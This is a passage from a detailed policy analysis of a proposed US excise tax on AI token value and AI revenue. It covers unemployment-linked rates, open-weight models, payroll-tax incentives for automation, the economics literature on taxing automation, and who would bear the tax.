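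Taxing revenue avoids these difficulties because revenue is already in dollars and auditors already check it, but it is hard to decide which revenue comes from AI. Suppose a software company charges $30 a month for a package that includes email, a spreadsheet and an AI writing assistant. It owes 9 cents a month on each subscription if it attributes $3 of the price to the assistant, and 45 cents if it attributes $15. Search engines are harder still, because the people who read an AI-written answer pay nothing and the advertisers beside it pay for attention.

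The token measure limits how much a company can save by attributing less of its revenue to AI. A company whose tokens are worth $12 billion at market prices, and whose true AI revenue is also $12 billion, should owe $360 million. Even if it attributes none of its revenue to AI, it would still owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens, or $240 million. Underreporting could therefore cut its tax by at most a third, provided officials value the tokens correctly.

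Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a simpler design, a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. They think governments could enforce it with existing methods of tracking computing power, and they like that it would collect money where people use AI, even if the computers are elsewhere. Casar's revenue measure would work much the same way. But a surcharge on sales raises nothing from AI that a company gives away or uses itself, which only the bill's token measure would tax.

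### Rates that rise with unemployment

The starting rates apply while U-4 is 5 percent or less. U-4 is an unemployment rate that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think no job is available, so it usually runs a few tenths of a percentage point above the headline rate. Headline unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so the starting rates would have applied.

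U-4 is a sensible choice for a law about AI because, unlike the headline rate, it still counts for a time a copywriter who gives up looking for work after a year of rejections. But both rates count a copywriter as employed if her client cuts her hours in half. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 through 2031 to study effects of AI such as lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary work. The results would not change the tax rate unless Congress rewrote the formula.

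Above 5 percent, both rates rise by formulas in the bill. PolicyRisk and Osmonbekov report the increase but not its steepness, which largely determines whether the tax can do what Casar wants. A useful benchmark is a rate that rises in proportion to U-4, which would keep revenue per unemployed person constant if AI sales stayed the same. The table applies that benchmark to the company with $40 billion of revenue and tokens worth $50 billion. Only the 5 percent row shows the bill's own rates.

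| U-4 | Token rate | Revenue rate | Company's tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the bill's rates) | 2.0% | 3.0% | $1.2 billion |
| 7% (benchmark) | 2.8% | 4.2% | $1.68 billion |
| 10% (benchmark) | 4.0% | 6.0% | $2.4 billion |
| 20% (benchmark) | 8.0% | 12.0% | $4.8 billion |

Even these increases could fall short of Casar's goal of replacing every job that AI eliminates. When U-4 is 7 percent, it is 2 percentage points above the 5 percent baseline. At 20 percent, it is 15 points above, which represents seven and a half times as many people. The benchmark tax rises less than threefold over the same range, so AI sales would have to grow to about 2.6 times their earlier level for revenue to keep pace. Sales might well grow that much, since AI could hardly put that many people out of work unless businesses were buying much more of it.

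The formula also determines how often the token measure sets a company's tax. If both rates rise in proportion, as in the table, the token measure still applies once V exceeds 1.5 times R. If both rise by the same number of percentage points, say to 6 and 7 percent, it applies once V exceeds only about 1.17 times R. Free and internal use would then raise many more companies' taxes.

A successful jobs program would reduce its own funding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people in publicly funded jobs as employed. Suppose AI pushed U-4 to 8 percent and the Work Protection Administration, the agency the bill would create, funded enough jobs to bring it back to 5 percent. The tax would then fall to its starting rates. If those rates didn't raise enough to pay everyone already hired, some workers would lose their jobs and unemployment would rise again, probably settling between 5 and 8 percent.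 Congress could fix this by counting the program's workers as unemployed when setting the tax rate, but according to Leddy, the bill uses the bureau's published rate.

### A recession would raise the tax too

The tax would rise with any significant job loss, whatever the cause, although Casar told DealBook that it "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss." After the financial crisis of 2008, headline unemployment stayed above 5 percent for about seven years. In April 2020, during the pandemic, it reached nearly 15 percent. Casar's formula would have raised the tax on AI in both periods, even though AI didn't cause the unemployment.

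The tax could also stay at its starting rates even if AI eliminated many office jobs. This could happen during a construction boom if the people who lost those jobs found other work, perhaps at lower pay.

There is a reasonable case for letting the tax rise in an ordinary recession. People who lose their jobs because of a banking crisis need work as much as people who lose them to software, and a program that had to check why applicants lost their jobs would turn some of them away. Spending the revenue on wages would also help the economy, since people who have been out of work tend to spend most of what they earn.

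The drawback is that AI companies would face a higher tax just as their customers were cutting back. Under most federal taxes, people and companies owe less when their incomes and profits fall in a recession, which eases the strain on them. A company that was losing money would still owe an excise on its revenue. At the benchmark rates, the $40 billion company would owe an extra $1.2 billion at 10 percent unemployment, in a year when investors might be reluctant to lend to it. The Treasury's power to suspend the tax in an extraordinary emergency might help in another pandemic, but an ordinary recession would be unlikely to qualify.

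The tax could raise a lot of money even if unemployment stayed low. The rates would stay low too, but they would apply to a very large and growing industry. The $40 billion company would owe $1.2 billion a year even if no one ever lost a job to AI. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, is therefore only partly right when she says in the press release from Casar's office that the tax "will raise little revenue" if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs.

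A formula that responded only to job losses caused by AI would be fairer to AI companies, but no reliable count of those losses exists, and companies would have billions of dollars at stake in keeping an official count low. The unemployment rate is a crude substitute but probably the best one available. The trigger is easier to defend as a way to pay for jobs in hard times than as a way to charge AI companies for the harm they do.

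### The Universal Service Fund

In his op-ed, Casar took the idea of an adjustable rate from the Universal Service Fund. The fund helps pay for telephone service for poor households, rural networks, and internet connections in schools, libraries and rural clinics. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission estimates what these programs will cost and divides that by the revenue telephone companies expect from interstate and international service. The result is the percentage of that revenue the companies must pay. If the programs will cost $2 billion and the companies expect $10 billion in revenue, the rate is 20 percent.

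The rate rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025. The programs' costs grew over those years, and the revenue subject to the fee shrank by more than half. Customers replaced long-distance calls with email, messaging and internet calls, and the fee does not apply to broadband revenue. As the revenue shrank, the commission had to raise the rate, which gave companies and customers another reason to move to services without the fee. Ramzanali's options for taxing data centers and cloud providers include expanding the fund.

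Casar's bill would base its tax rates on the unemployment rate and spend whatever the tax raises, whereas the Universal Service Fund sets its telephone fee to cover a budget. If customers moved to untaxed AI, the bill's rates would stay the same as long as unemployment did. The tax would therefore avoid the spiral that has pushed the telephone fee above a third of the taxed revenue, but it might not raise enough money for the jobs program.

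AI revenue is also growing quickly, while telephone companies have been losing the revenue that supports their fund. The danger for the AI tax would come later, if a rise in unemployment pushed the rates high enough to make customers look for alternatives. (How they might avoid the tax is a subject for a later section.)

The telephone fee's rate is set quarterly, so it can follow a sudden change within months. But Casar's tax is annual, so a jump in unemployment in the spring might not bring in more money until the following year. The WPA employed millions of people within its first year, and a new jobs program that had to wait for tax receipts would struggle to match that.

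Opponents of the telephone fee argued that Congress had illegally given its taxing power to the commission, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025. Casar's bill is less open to the same challenge because Congress would set the formula, and officials would have little choice about the rate except in an emergency.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model often has no seller to tax, so the bill would tax the company that deploys it, but only if the company uses the model to reduce its workforce costs.

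Only the part of the tax that covers open-weight models depends on what happens to workers. Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, says in the press release that the bill taxes "certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts," which is true only of that part.

"Workforce costs" is broader than layoffs. It could include shorter hours, lower pay and positions that a company decides not to fill, so the rule might reach some of the lost entry-level jobs that layoff figures miss. But nearly every business use of AI saves somebody time. An architect who uses an open-weight model to write up meeting notes has reduced her workforce costs only if she would otherwise have hired an assistant. Nobody else can know whether she would have, and she may not be sure herself.

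Tax officials could avoid questions about motive by presuming that a company owes the tax if its wage bill falls after it installs an AI model. This would be easier to check, but it would catch companies that shrank because they lost customers, and miss growing companies that would have hired more people without it.

Even when the rule applies, the tax may be tiny. Job cuts determine whether a company owes anything, but the amount depends on the price of tokens, and open-weight models are often cheap. Suppose an insurer downloads a model to process claims and runs 2 trillion tokens through it in a year. If cloud companies charge 50 cents per million tokens for the same model, those tokens are worth $1 million and the insurer owes $20,000. If the model replaces 200 clerks who each cost $60,000 a year, the insurer saves $12 million. The tax would be less than 0.2 percent of the savings, or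 $100 per clerk, which is too little to make an insurer keep its clerks.

The rule has a sensible purpose. If every use of an open-weight model were taxed, students and hobbyists who run models on their laptops would have to file returns, and a complete exemption would favor open-weight models over the ones that providers sell. Casar's compromise still favors open-weight models somewhat. An accounting firm that used one to take on more clients, without cutting its workforce costs, would owe nothing. If the firm bought the same work from Anthropic, Anthropic would owe tax on the sale.

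Many cloud companies host open-weight models and charge customers by the token. These companies sell access to a foundation model, so they seem to fall under the general rule. But Casar's office says the company deploying the model would pay the tax, and the cloud company and its customer could each claim that the other is deploying it. The Treasury's rules would have to assign the tax to one of them.

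### What changed after the op-ed

Casar's bill is more detailed than his op-ed and differs from it on most of the points that matter to a taxpayer.

| | Op-ed (May 2026) | Bill (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it taxes | Number of tokens and computing power | Larger of token value and AI revenue |
| Rates | None given | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue at first |
| Corporate use | Higher rate than for individuals | No higher rate in PolicyRisk's or Osmonbekov's account |
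| Adjustment | Enough to replace the jobs AI eliminates | Formula based on U-4 |
| Open-weight models | No special rule | Deploying company pays if it cuts workforce costs |
| Start | As soon as possible | One year after enactment |

Dropping computing power as a measure for the tax matters most for training. Under the op-ed's plan, a company that spent $5 billion training a model would have owed tax before it had any customers. The bill's measures fit the later stage, when people use the model, because nobody sells the tokens that a model reads during training, so they have no obvious market price. The change makes the tax easier on new companies, but it also gives up a measure that is hard to fake, since data centers are large and their electricity use is easy to check.

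However, computing power would have been a poor measure of a company's ability to pay. A provider with old, inefficient chips would owe more than a competitor doing the same work with new ones, even though its profits might be smaller. With a tax on revenue, both would owe the same on the same sales.

Dropping the higher rate for corporations makes the tax much simpler to collect, but that rate was the op-ed's main way of concentrating the tax on the customers most likely to replace workers.

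## Does US tax law reward replacing workers, and would an AI tax fix it?

US tax law gives employers a reason to replace workers, because they pay payroll tax on wages and no equivalent tax on AI. Casar called the saving "functionally a tax break," and his office says the August bill would help cancel it out. The tax break is usually small compared with the wages an employer saves, and a 3 percent tax on AI sales would offset only part of the break.

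### Taxes on wages, machines and AI services

An employer's half of the payroll tax is 7.65 percent of each worker's wages, with 6.2 percent going to Social Security, up to an annual limit, and 1.45 percent to Medicare. Employers also owe unemployment insurance taxes, which are usually much smaller, and workers owe income tax on their pay. Employers owe no payroll tax on what they spend on machines, software or AI, although some states charge sales tax on software.

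Income tax treats wages and AI services alike. A business pays income tax on its profit, and it generally deducts both wages and AI bills from its revenue in the year it pays them. At the 21 percent corporate rate, $100 spent on either lowers its tax by $21. Wages are deductible just as robots are, though a post on OnLabor, a blog about labor law, could suggest otherwise because it contrasts the write-off for a robot with the payroll tax on an employee.

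Machines can have another tax advantage. Businesses traditionally had to deduct the price of a machine over the years they expected to use it. The 2025 tax law permanently lets them deduct the full price of most equipment in the year they buy it, a rule called full expensing.

Economists disagree about whether full expensing, which lets a business deduct the whole price of a machine in the first year, favors machines over workers. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank, argue in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that it does. In their example, one business pays $500,000 over ten years for a machine, and another pays an employee the same amount over the same period. The first can deduct all $500,000 in the first year, while the second has to spread its deductions over the decade. Watson disagrees in *Increasing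 the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes on investment. He argues that employers already deduct wages as soon as they pay them, so full expensing only gives machines the same treatment.

Each is right about a different buyer. A company that pays cash for a machine deducts the price in the year it pays, as it would with wages. A company that pays in ten yearly installments deducts the full price in the first year, before it has paid most of it. On a $500,000 machine, at a 21 percent tax rate, that saves it $105,000 in tax in the first year instead of $10,500 a year for ten years. If having money a year sooner is worth 5 percent, the early deduction is worth about $20,000, or 4 percent of the machine's price. A company that borrows can usually deduct interest as well, which is why Wamhoff and his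 colleagues also want Congress to limit interest deductions.

A company that buys AI by the token gets no early deduction, because it deducts each bill as it pays. The early deduction goes to whoever buys the chips, usually the AI provider or a cloud company, and helps the customer only if it lowers prices. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have proposed restricting or ending this write-off for data centers, according to Leddy.

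### An $80,000 worker and $20,000 of AI

An employer pays $6,120 in payroll tax on an $80,000 salary, which brings the cost of the worker to $86,120 before benefits. If AI costing $20,000 a year could do the whole job, and the provider passed on all of a 3 percent tax, the employer would pay an extra $600 for the AI. That $600 is about a tenth of the payroll tax the employer would save by replacing the worker.

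Hardly any employer would change its mind over a $600 AI tax, since replacing the worker would still save it $65,520 a year instead of $66,120. The AI tax rate would have to be about 31 percent to match the $6,120 payroll tax. If the rate rose in proportion to unemployment and reached 12 percent, the AI tax would be $2,400, still much less than the payroll tax.

The AI tax works better when AI costs nearly as much as the worker. Without any taxes, the employer would replace its $80,000 worker only if AI cost less than $80,000. Payroll tax raises that threshold to $86,120, so the employer replaces the worker because of the tax whenever AI costs between those two amounts. A 3 percent AI tax would lower the threshold to about $83,600, removing roughly two-fifths of the distortion. A rate of 7.65 percent would remove all of it.

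By this measure, Casar's tax goes some way toward what he called "leveling the playing field." But if AI prices keep falling, a job will not stay in that narrow range for long. An AI system that costs $84,000 this year may cost $60,000 next year, and then neither tax would affect the decision to replace the worker. Casar's tax would still delay the replacement, which he counts as a benefit.

The example leaves out several costs. Employers that eliminate a job often also save the cost of health insurance and a retirement plan. But someone has to set up the AI and catch its mistakes. If this takes a fifth of a similar worker's time, the employer spends about $17,200 on that work, and its payroll tax saving shrinks to $4,896. AI may also do a small part of many jobs without replacing anyone. The example counts only the employer's half of the payroll tax, but the worker's half and income tax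 also widen the gap between what an employer pays and what a worker takes home.

### How heavily the government taxes labor and capital

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) makes a much fuller comparison by estimating effective tax rates, which combine all the main taxes on the income from a worker's labor or a machine's use.

The estimated tax rate on labor was 25.5 percent. This combined both halves of the payroll tax, 15.3 percent, with an average income tax of about 10 percent, adjusted for benefits that employers provide. The rate rose to 33.5 percent when the estimate included the public benefits that people lose when they find work.

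The calculation for capital combined corporate tax with the taxes that investors pay on dividends, capital gains and interest, then subtracted the value of depreciation deductions. It was done separately for different kinds of businesses and for investments paid for with shares or with debt. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Faster deductions accounted for about half of the decline from 2000 to the 2010s.

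The effective tax rate on an investment can fall below zero. With full expensing, the effective rate on a debt-financed investment is roughly the tax rate lenders pay on their interest income minus the corporate tax rate. If lenders pay 17 percent and the company's rate is 21 percent, the effective rate is about minus 4 percent, which is a subsidy.

Acemoglu and his colleagues then asked how this difference affects employment. In their model, companies assign each task to a worker or a machine, and they automate every task that a machine does more cheaply. When the two costs are almost equal, automating the task saves a company very little, but somebody still loses work. When the government taxes labor too heavily, companies automate too many of these borderline tasks.

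The researchers compared the tax system of the 2010s with several alternatives.

| Tax system | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s system | 25.5% | 10% | None | No change |
| Best taxes on labor and capital | 18.22% | 26.65% | None | +4.02% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% |
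| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% |

The best tax system needs no automation tax. An automation tax helps only if Congress cannot or will not fix the taxes on labor and capital, and the benefit is small. On its own, it would make people better off by the equivalent of 0.09 percent of their consumption, compared with 0.38 percent under the best system.

Their automation tax is also very different from Casar's. It applies only to tasks that people still do relatively well, and it stops companies from automating a task unless doing so cuts costs by more than 10.15 percent. Replacing the $80,000 worker with $20,000 of AI cuts costs by about 77 percent, so the company would still do it. Casar's tax applies to every use of a covered model, including work that AI does far better than people, where the researchers would often subsidize machines. Their paper therefore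 supports his complaint about the tax system much more than it supports his remedy.

### Challenges to the estimates

The journal that published the paper by Acemoglu and his colleagues also printed criticisms by two other economists, Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick. Zwick mainly objected to the paper's assumption that investors supply about 6.5 percent more capital if they keep 10 percent more of their returns. He cited research that found a response roughly ten times as large or more. If he is right, a higher tax on capital would drive away much more investment than the paper assumed, and the best rate would be well below 26.65 percent.

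Zwick also pointed out that faster deductions only delay a company's taxes, which matters little when interest rates are low. Rates have risen since 2020, so an early deduction is now worth more. The 2025 law also made full expensing permanent. Both changes suggest that the tax system still favors equipment.

Katz doubted that tax officials could tell which tasks are on the borderline. A driverless truck could create new markets and more local delivery jobs by making transport cheaper, even if it might seem to replace a driver for little benefit. He also cited French research in which automation increased employment in industries with foreign competitors, where a factory that does not automate may lose all its jobs to one abroad.

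Watson questioned whether the government taxes capital more lightly than labor. He cited work by economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that taxes on labor were only slightly higher than taxes on capital in 2018. Their figures cover all capital, though, while the lowest rates in the 2020 paper are for new equipment and software, the kinds most likely to replace people. Watson concedes much of the point in his other argument. He says full expensing reduces the tax on a break-even investment to zero, which he considers good because investment makes workers more productive and raises their wages.

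The broad finding that US taxes favor equipment over labor is fairly secure. Even Zwick considered it relatively uncontroversial that taxes on capital had fallen. Estimates of how many jobs this eliminates are much less certain.

### Why economists object to taxing what businesses use

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with enough freedom to tax incomes and consumer goods should not tax the things businesses use to make their products. Such a tax leads businesses to choose more wasteful production methods. The government can raise the same money by taxing what people earn or buy, and the economy will produce more.

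Suppose a law firm can review a contract with $100 of AI or $110 of a paralegal's time, so it chooses AI. A 15 percent tax raises the price of the AI to $115, so the firm uses the paralegal instead. The government collects nothing from the tax, and the review now uses $10 more of the economy's resources.

That conclusion assumes the paralegal could otherwise be doing other work worth $110. If she would otherwise be unemployed, her time costs the economy less. Acemoglu and his colleagues assume that people typically value their working time at 15 percent less than their wage. In that case her work costs the economy about $94, and the AI was the wasteful choice. This is the best economic argument for Casar's tax, but it applies only when the difference in cost is small. If the AI cost $20, the review would still be cheaper with AI by any reasonable measure.

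Critics of AI taxes rely heavily on the Diamond and Mirrlees result. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that a tax on chips or data centers raises costs early in production, before anyone has made a final product. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, adds that such a tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. Both objections concern taxes on computing power, which Casar's bill dropped, but Cato's also applies to his tax when the customer is a business.

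### When economists make an exception

Several economists have found that taxing automation can make sense because governments can't set taxes as freely as Diamond and Mirrlees assumed. A tax office knows how much people earn, but not which of them would have earned more without a robot, so it can't easily pay each of those people the right compensation. A tax on robots can help by slowing the fall in their wages.

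Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2020) that the case for taxing robots depends on whether workers can change occupation. Their model divides jobs into routine work, which robots can do, and other work. Young people can choose which kind to train for, but many older routine workers can no longer switch. They conclude that the government should tax robots while those older workers are still working and stop once they have retired. A permanent tax would encourage young people to train for jobs that robots do better.

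This argument would support an AI tax that protected, say, 55-year-old bookkeepers who could not realistically retrain. The argument is weaker if the tax mainly protects people in their early twenties, who seem to have been harmed most so far but have the most time to choose another career. A graduate who has just finished an accounting degree is somewhere between the two.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning considered a government that can tax incomes at different rates but cannot compensate each person separately. They worked out formulas for the best tax using evidence on how robots and imports affect people at different income levels. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the best tax on robots was 1 to 3.7 percent of their value. The best tax on imports was only 0.03 to 0.11 percent.

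Casar's starting rate of 3 percent of revenue falls within the range for robots, but this is weak support for it because those robots mostly replaced factory workers, while AI threatens many higher-paid office workers. If AI lowers the pay of lawyers more than cleaners, it may reduce inequality, which would weaken or even reverse the argument for taxing it. Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, whereas Casar's rates would rise if AI put more people out of work.

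In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume that AI lowers the pay of "cognitive" (office) workers relative to manual workers. While cognitive workers earn more, AI narrows the pay gap, so subsidizing AI makes it easier for the government to redistribute income. Once AI has reduced cognitive workers' pay so much that they start to consider manual jobs, it makes the gap worse, and they conclude that the government should tax it.

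They think this point could come soon, but do not estimate a date or a tax rate. The model also has only two kinds of workers and no unemployment. It treats a law firm's partner and a graduate looking for a first job as the same kind of worker, though AI may make one richer while keeping the other from finding work.

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that, in a model of the US economy, the best robot tax is zero under its main assumptions, even though automation displaces unskilled workers.

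Falk and Tsoukalas make a stronger case for a tax, described in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that layoffs harm other businesses because people without wages buy less. A company that replaces its workers saves all of their pay but loses only a tiny part of its own sales, so it has no reason to consider the wider damage. A tax could make it pay for that damage, much as a pollution tax does.

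This argument avoids the Diamond and Mirrlees objection because the tax corrects a harm. But the argument depends on how much total spending falls. If the company's owners spend their extra profits, or the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates and encourages people to borrow, other businesses may lose few sales. A tax designed for this purpose should apply to layoffs, while Casar's also applies to AI use that displaces nobody.

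### If AI does most of the work

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a more extreme future, in which machines can do nearly all valuable work. They recommend different taxes at different stages.

One proposal is to rely mainly on taxes on earnings and consumer spending for now. As wages become a smaller part of the economy, taxes on earnings would raise less, and consumption taxes would have to become the main source of revenue. A consumption tax also reaches people who live on their investments, because they pay it when they eventually spend their money.

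Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes at this stage, but only when the customer is not a business. A family paying $20 a month for a chatbot would owe the tax. An insurer using the same model to process claims would not, because the government would tax the final insurance policy instead. This is nearly the opposite of Casar's original plan to charge big corporations a higher rate than individuals.

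They would tax computing power and robots only later, if AI systems ran much of the economy and used its resources for purposes other than human consumption. A tax on what people buy would then miss most of the economy. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital is about 4 percent, which is how much more people value having something now than a year later. A higher rate would give people more today but leave less capital to grow.

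Their analysis is only a partial test of Casar's plan, because they studied taxes as a way to raise money and deliberately left out taxes meant to change how companies use technology. Casar wants his tax to do both. Korinek also advises Anthropic on economics without pay, as Brookings' *Future tax policy* discloses, though the company had no say in the work.

### Taxing profits or capital instead

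Many critics of AI taxes agree with Casar that the government relies too much on taxing wages. It expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 but only $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Congressional Budget Office figures in Bloomberg Government. This reliance could become a serious problem if AI moves income from workers to shareholders.

Researchers disagree about how seriously automation would strain government budgets. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modeled the 27 countries of the European Union. In their main scenario, automation increases output by 12 percent, but government deficits rise by nearly 1 percent of the economy because more income goes to lightly taxed capital. This scenario assumes people want more health care and education as they get richer. If governments provided only the current amount, deficits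 would fall by 1.5 percent of the economy. The model leaves out any increase in unemployment.

US projections are more encouraging. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, discuss scenarios by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. In all of them, AI lowers the federal debt expected in 2056 by 39 to 49 percent of GDP. The debt would still grow from 101 percent of GDP to at least 126 percent. It grows least when workers lose their jobs to AI and most of the gains go to the rich. If the government taxed those gains at the same rates as ordinary income, the debt would fall below its current level.

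Gordon and Patel conclude that Congress should strengthen taxes on capital income instead of singling out AI. Their options include higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains (the profits people make when they sell investments). They also suggest ending a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains from before they inherited an asset. Under that rule, if someone buys shares for $1 million and they are worth $10 million when she dies, nobody pays income tax on the $9 million gain.

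Wamhoff and his colleagues at ITEP want many of the same reforms, although they do not endorse a single approach to AI. They discuss taxing the wealthiest investors on their gains each year, even on assets they have not sold. They would also make it harder for companies to report their profits in low-tax countries and have businesses deduct the price of a machine gradually as it wears out. Gradual deductions would remove the advantage of buying equipment on credit, but they would not affect the payroll tax saving from AI sold by the token.

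The Tax Foundation would keep full expensing and tax the profits that remain. There is a good economic argument for this. Suppose investors will put $100 million into AI chips only if they earn 8 percent, or $108 million back after a year. With full expensing, a company with other profits saves $21 million in tax when it buys the chips, and a year later it pays $22.68 million in tax on the $108 million. At an 8 percent return, $21 million grows to $22.68 million in a year, so the tax does not discourage the investment.

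If the chips bring in $150 million instead, the company pays $31.5 million, and the government comes out $8.82 million ahead. The tax therefore falls only on unusually high returns, which economists call rents. A 3 percent tax on revenue would take $3.24 million even when the chips earned only the $108 million that investors required. The company would then have to raise its prices or not invest.

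This approach works less well for companies without other profits, because they can't use the deduction at once, and many AI companies have none. Korinek and Lockwood, who also favor taxing rents, add that a high return may reflect the risk investors took. Several AI companies may fail for every one that makes a fortune.

Irwin and colleagues take the opposite view, rating a corporate tax as a high risk to innovation and a token tax as a low one. They also prefer token taxes because auditors can check them and the amount owed depends on how much AI people use. They are right about the connection to use, but their innovation rating is hard to accept for a well-designed profits tax, which spares companies that are losing money.

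### Casar's reply about unprofitable AI companies

Casar answers these critics, as he does in his op-ed, that layoffs may come years before AI companies make money. He is right that a tax on those companies' profits could raise nothing in the meantime. Gordon and Patel say much the same about windfall taxes. Even after an AI company becomes profitable, it can use earlier losses to reduce its tax. The movement of profits abroad also supports his case. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already fails with large multinational companies.

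But Casar overlooks the companies that use AI to replace workers. Many of them are profitable, so the government can collect tax from them even before AI providers make a profit. The employer that replaces an $80,000 worker with $20,000 of AI increases its annual profit by $66,120. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it owes $13,885 more in tax, about 23 times the $600 AI tax.

The government loses money too if the worker stays unemployed. It loses $12,240 from both halves of the payroll tax and perhaps $8,000 in income tax. The extra corporate tax makes up all but about $6,400 of this, before counting any unemployment benefits. Casar's tax would cover less than a tenth of that shortfall. Raising the corporate rate from 21 to 31 percent would cover all of it in this example, but would also raise taxes on profits unrelated to AI.

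Corporate tax would raise less if competition forced the employer to cut its prices, because some of the savings would go to customers. It would raise nothing from a nonprofit hospital or a company that was losing money. An AI tax could raise money in all three cases, provided the hospital's use of AI was not exempt, so the two taxes work better together than Casar's argument suggests.

The federal government can also borrow while it waits for tax revenue, but Casar's jobs program would depend on a trust fund filled by the AI tax, so delays would matter more. Congress could instead borrow to hire people during a crisis and repay the money from later taxes on profits. That would add to the debt that worries Gordon and Patel, but it would avoid making AI more expensive for businesses that use it without replacing workers.

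## Could companies avoid the tax, and who would end up paying it?

Companies could avoid some of the tax, most easily by running open-weight models on their own computers. At the starting rates, though, few would save enough to justify the trouble. Casar wanted AI providers, rather than consumers, to owe the tax, but providers would probably pass much of it on to their business customers, who would pass some of it on to the public.

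### Who would bear the cost?

Economists call the way a tax's cost is finally divided its incidence, and it doesn't depend on who sends the money to the Treasury. Suppose a provider charges a law firm $1,000 a month for AI and owes $30 in tax. If the provider raises the price to $1,031, it still keeps about $1,000, and the law firm bears the cost. If it leaves the price alone, its shareholders bear the cost, or its employees do if it cuts their pay. A law firm facing the higher price can likewise charge its clients more, pay its staff less or accept a smaller profit.

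Whoever has fewer alternatives usually bears more of a tax. In a competitive market, the customers' share is roughly:

Customers' share = S / (S + D)

When the price rises by 1 percent, sellers expand supply by S percent and customers cut their purchases by D percent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that D is just above 1 in the short run. If providers can add capacity easily and S is 4, customers bear about 80 percent of the tax. If chips are scarce and S is 0.5, customers bear about a third. Their share would therefore probably grow over a few years, as providers had time to change how many data centers they build.

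The AI market is not perfectly competitive, because models differ and customers get used to them. Most firms in Demirer and colleagues' data mostly used one model. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that Anthropic's Sonnet models took customers from each other but not from rivals. A provider with loyal customers can more easily raise its price, but if it could gain by charging 3 percent more, it would probably have done so already.

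Some providers may absorb the tax for a while to keep growing. *How should AI be priced?*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper, interprets the simple per-token prices that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers as a sign that they put growth before short-term profit. If a company that loses money absorbed the tax, its investors would be paying it. Customers might not notice the tax even if they paid all of it, because a price that would have fallen from $10 to $5 might fall to $5.15 instead.

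The closest precedents are digital services taxes, which several European countries charge on the revenue of large internet companies. Britain introduced one in 2020, at 2 percent of what search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent, and Google added a 2 percent surcharge to advertisements that appear in Britain. In Austria, where the tax is 5 percent, Google added a 5 percent surcharge. American telephone companies also pass the Universal Service Fund fee on to customers, as a separate line on their bills.

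A company that adds a surcharge to cover the tax may still bear part of the tax itself. Google sells most of its advertising by auction, so an advertiser with a fixed budget can offset a 2 percent surcharge by bidding 2 percent less, which leaves Google with the loss. AI customers mostly pay published prices, so they can't lower their bids, although the largest can negotiate.

Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that an AI excise would be a "new, regressive tax" that consumers end up paying. A regressive tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. He is probably right about any part of the tax that businesses add to the price of ordinary goods, since poorer households spend a larger share of their income. But even if consumers bore the entire tax, each $1 billion it raised would cost the average US household only about $8 a year. The jobs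 program would also spend the money on people without work, which could easily outweigh the regressive effect.

Workers might also bear some of the tax. Economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that investors can move AI capital elsewhere when a government taxes it, leaving workers with fewer tools and lower wages. Michel (2026) agrees in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a Cato Institute article. This is a reasonable worry for an engineer whom AI makes more productive, but it applies less to a clerk whom AI would replace, because the clerk gains if the AI costs more. Their argument also concerns taxes on equipment, which owners can move more easily than they can move their American customers.

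Michel also argues that Casar's "tax break" for automation largely disappears because, as economists generally think, workers bear the cost of the payroll tax through lower pay. If wages are lower by the amount of the tax, an employer spends no more on a worker than it would without the tax. The argument is weakest for the lowest-paid workers, because the minimum wage limits how far their pay can fall.

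### Running an open-weight model in-house

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would owe the tax only if it used the model to cut workforce costs.

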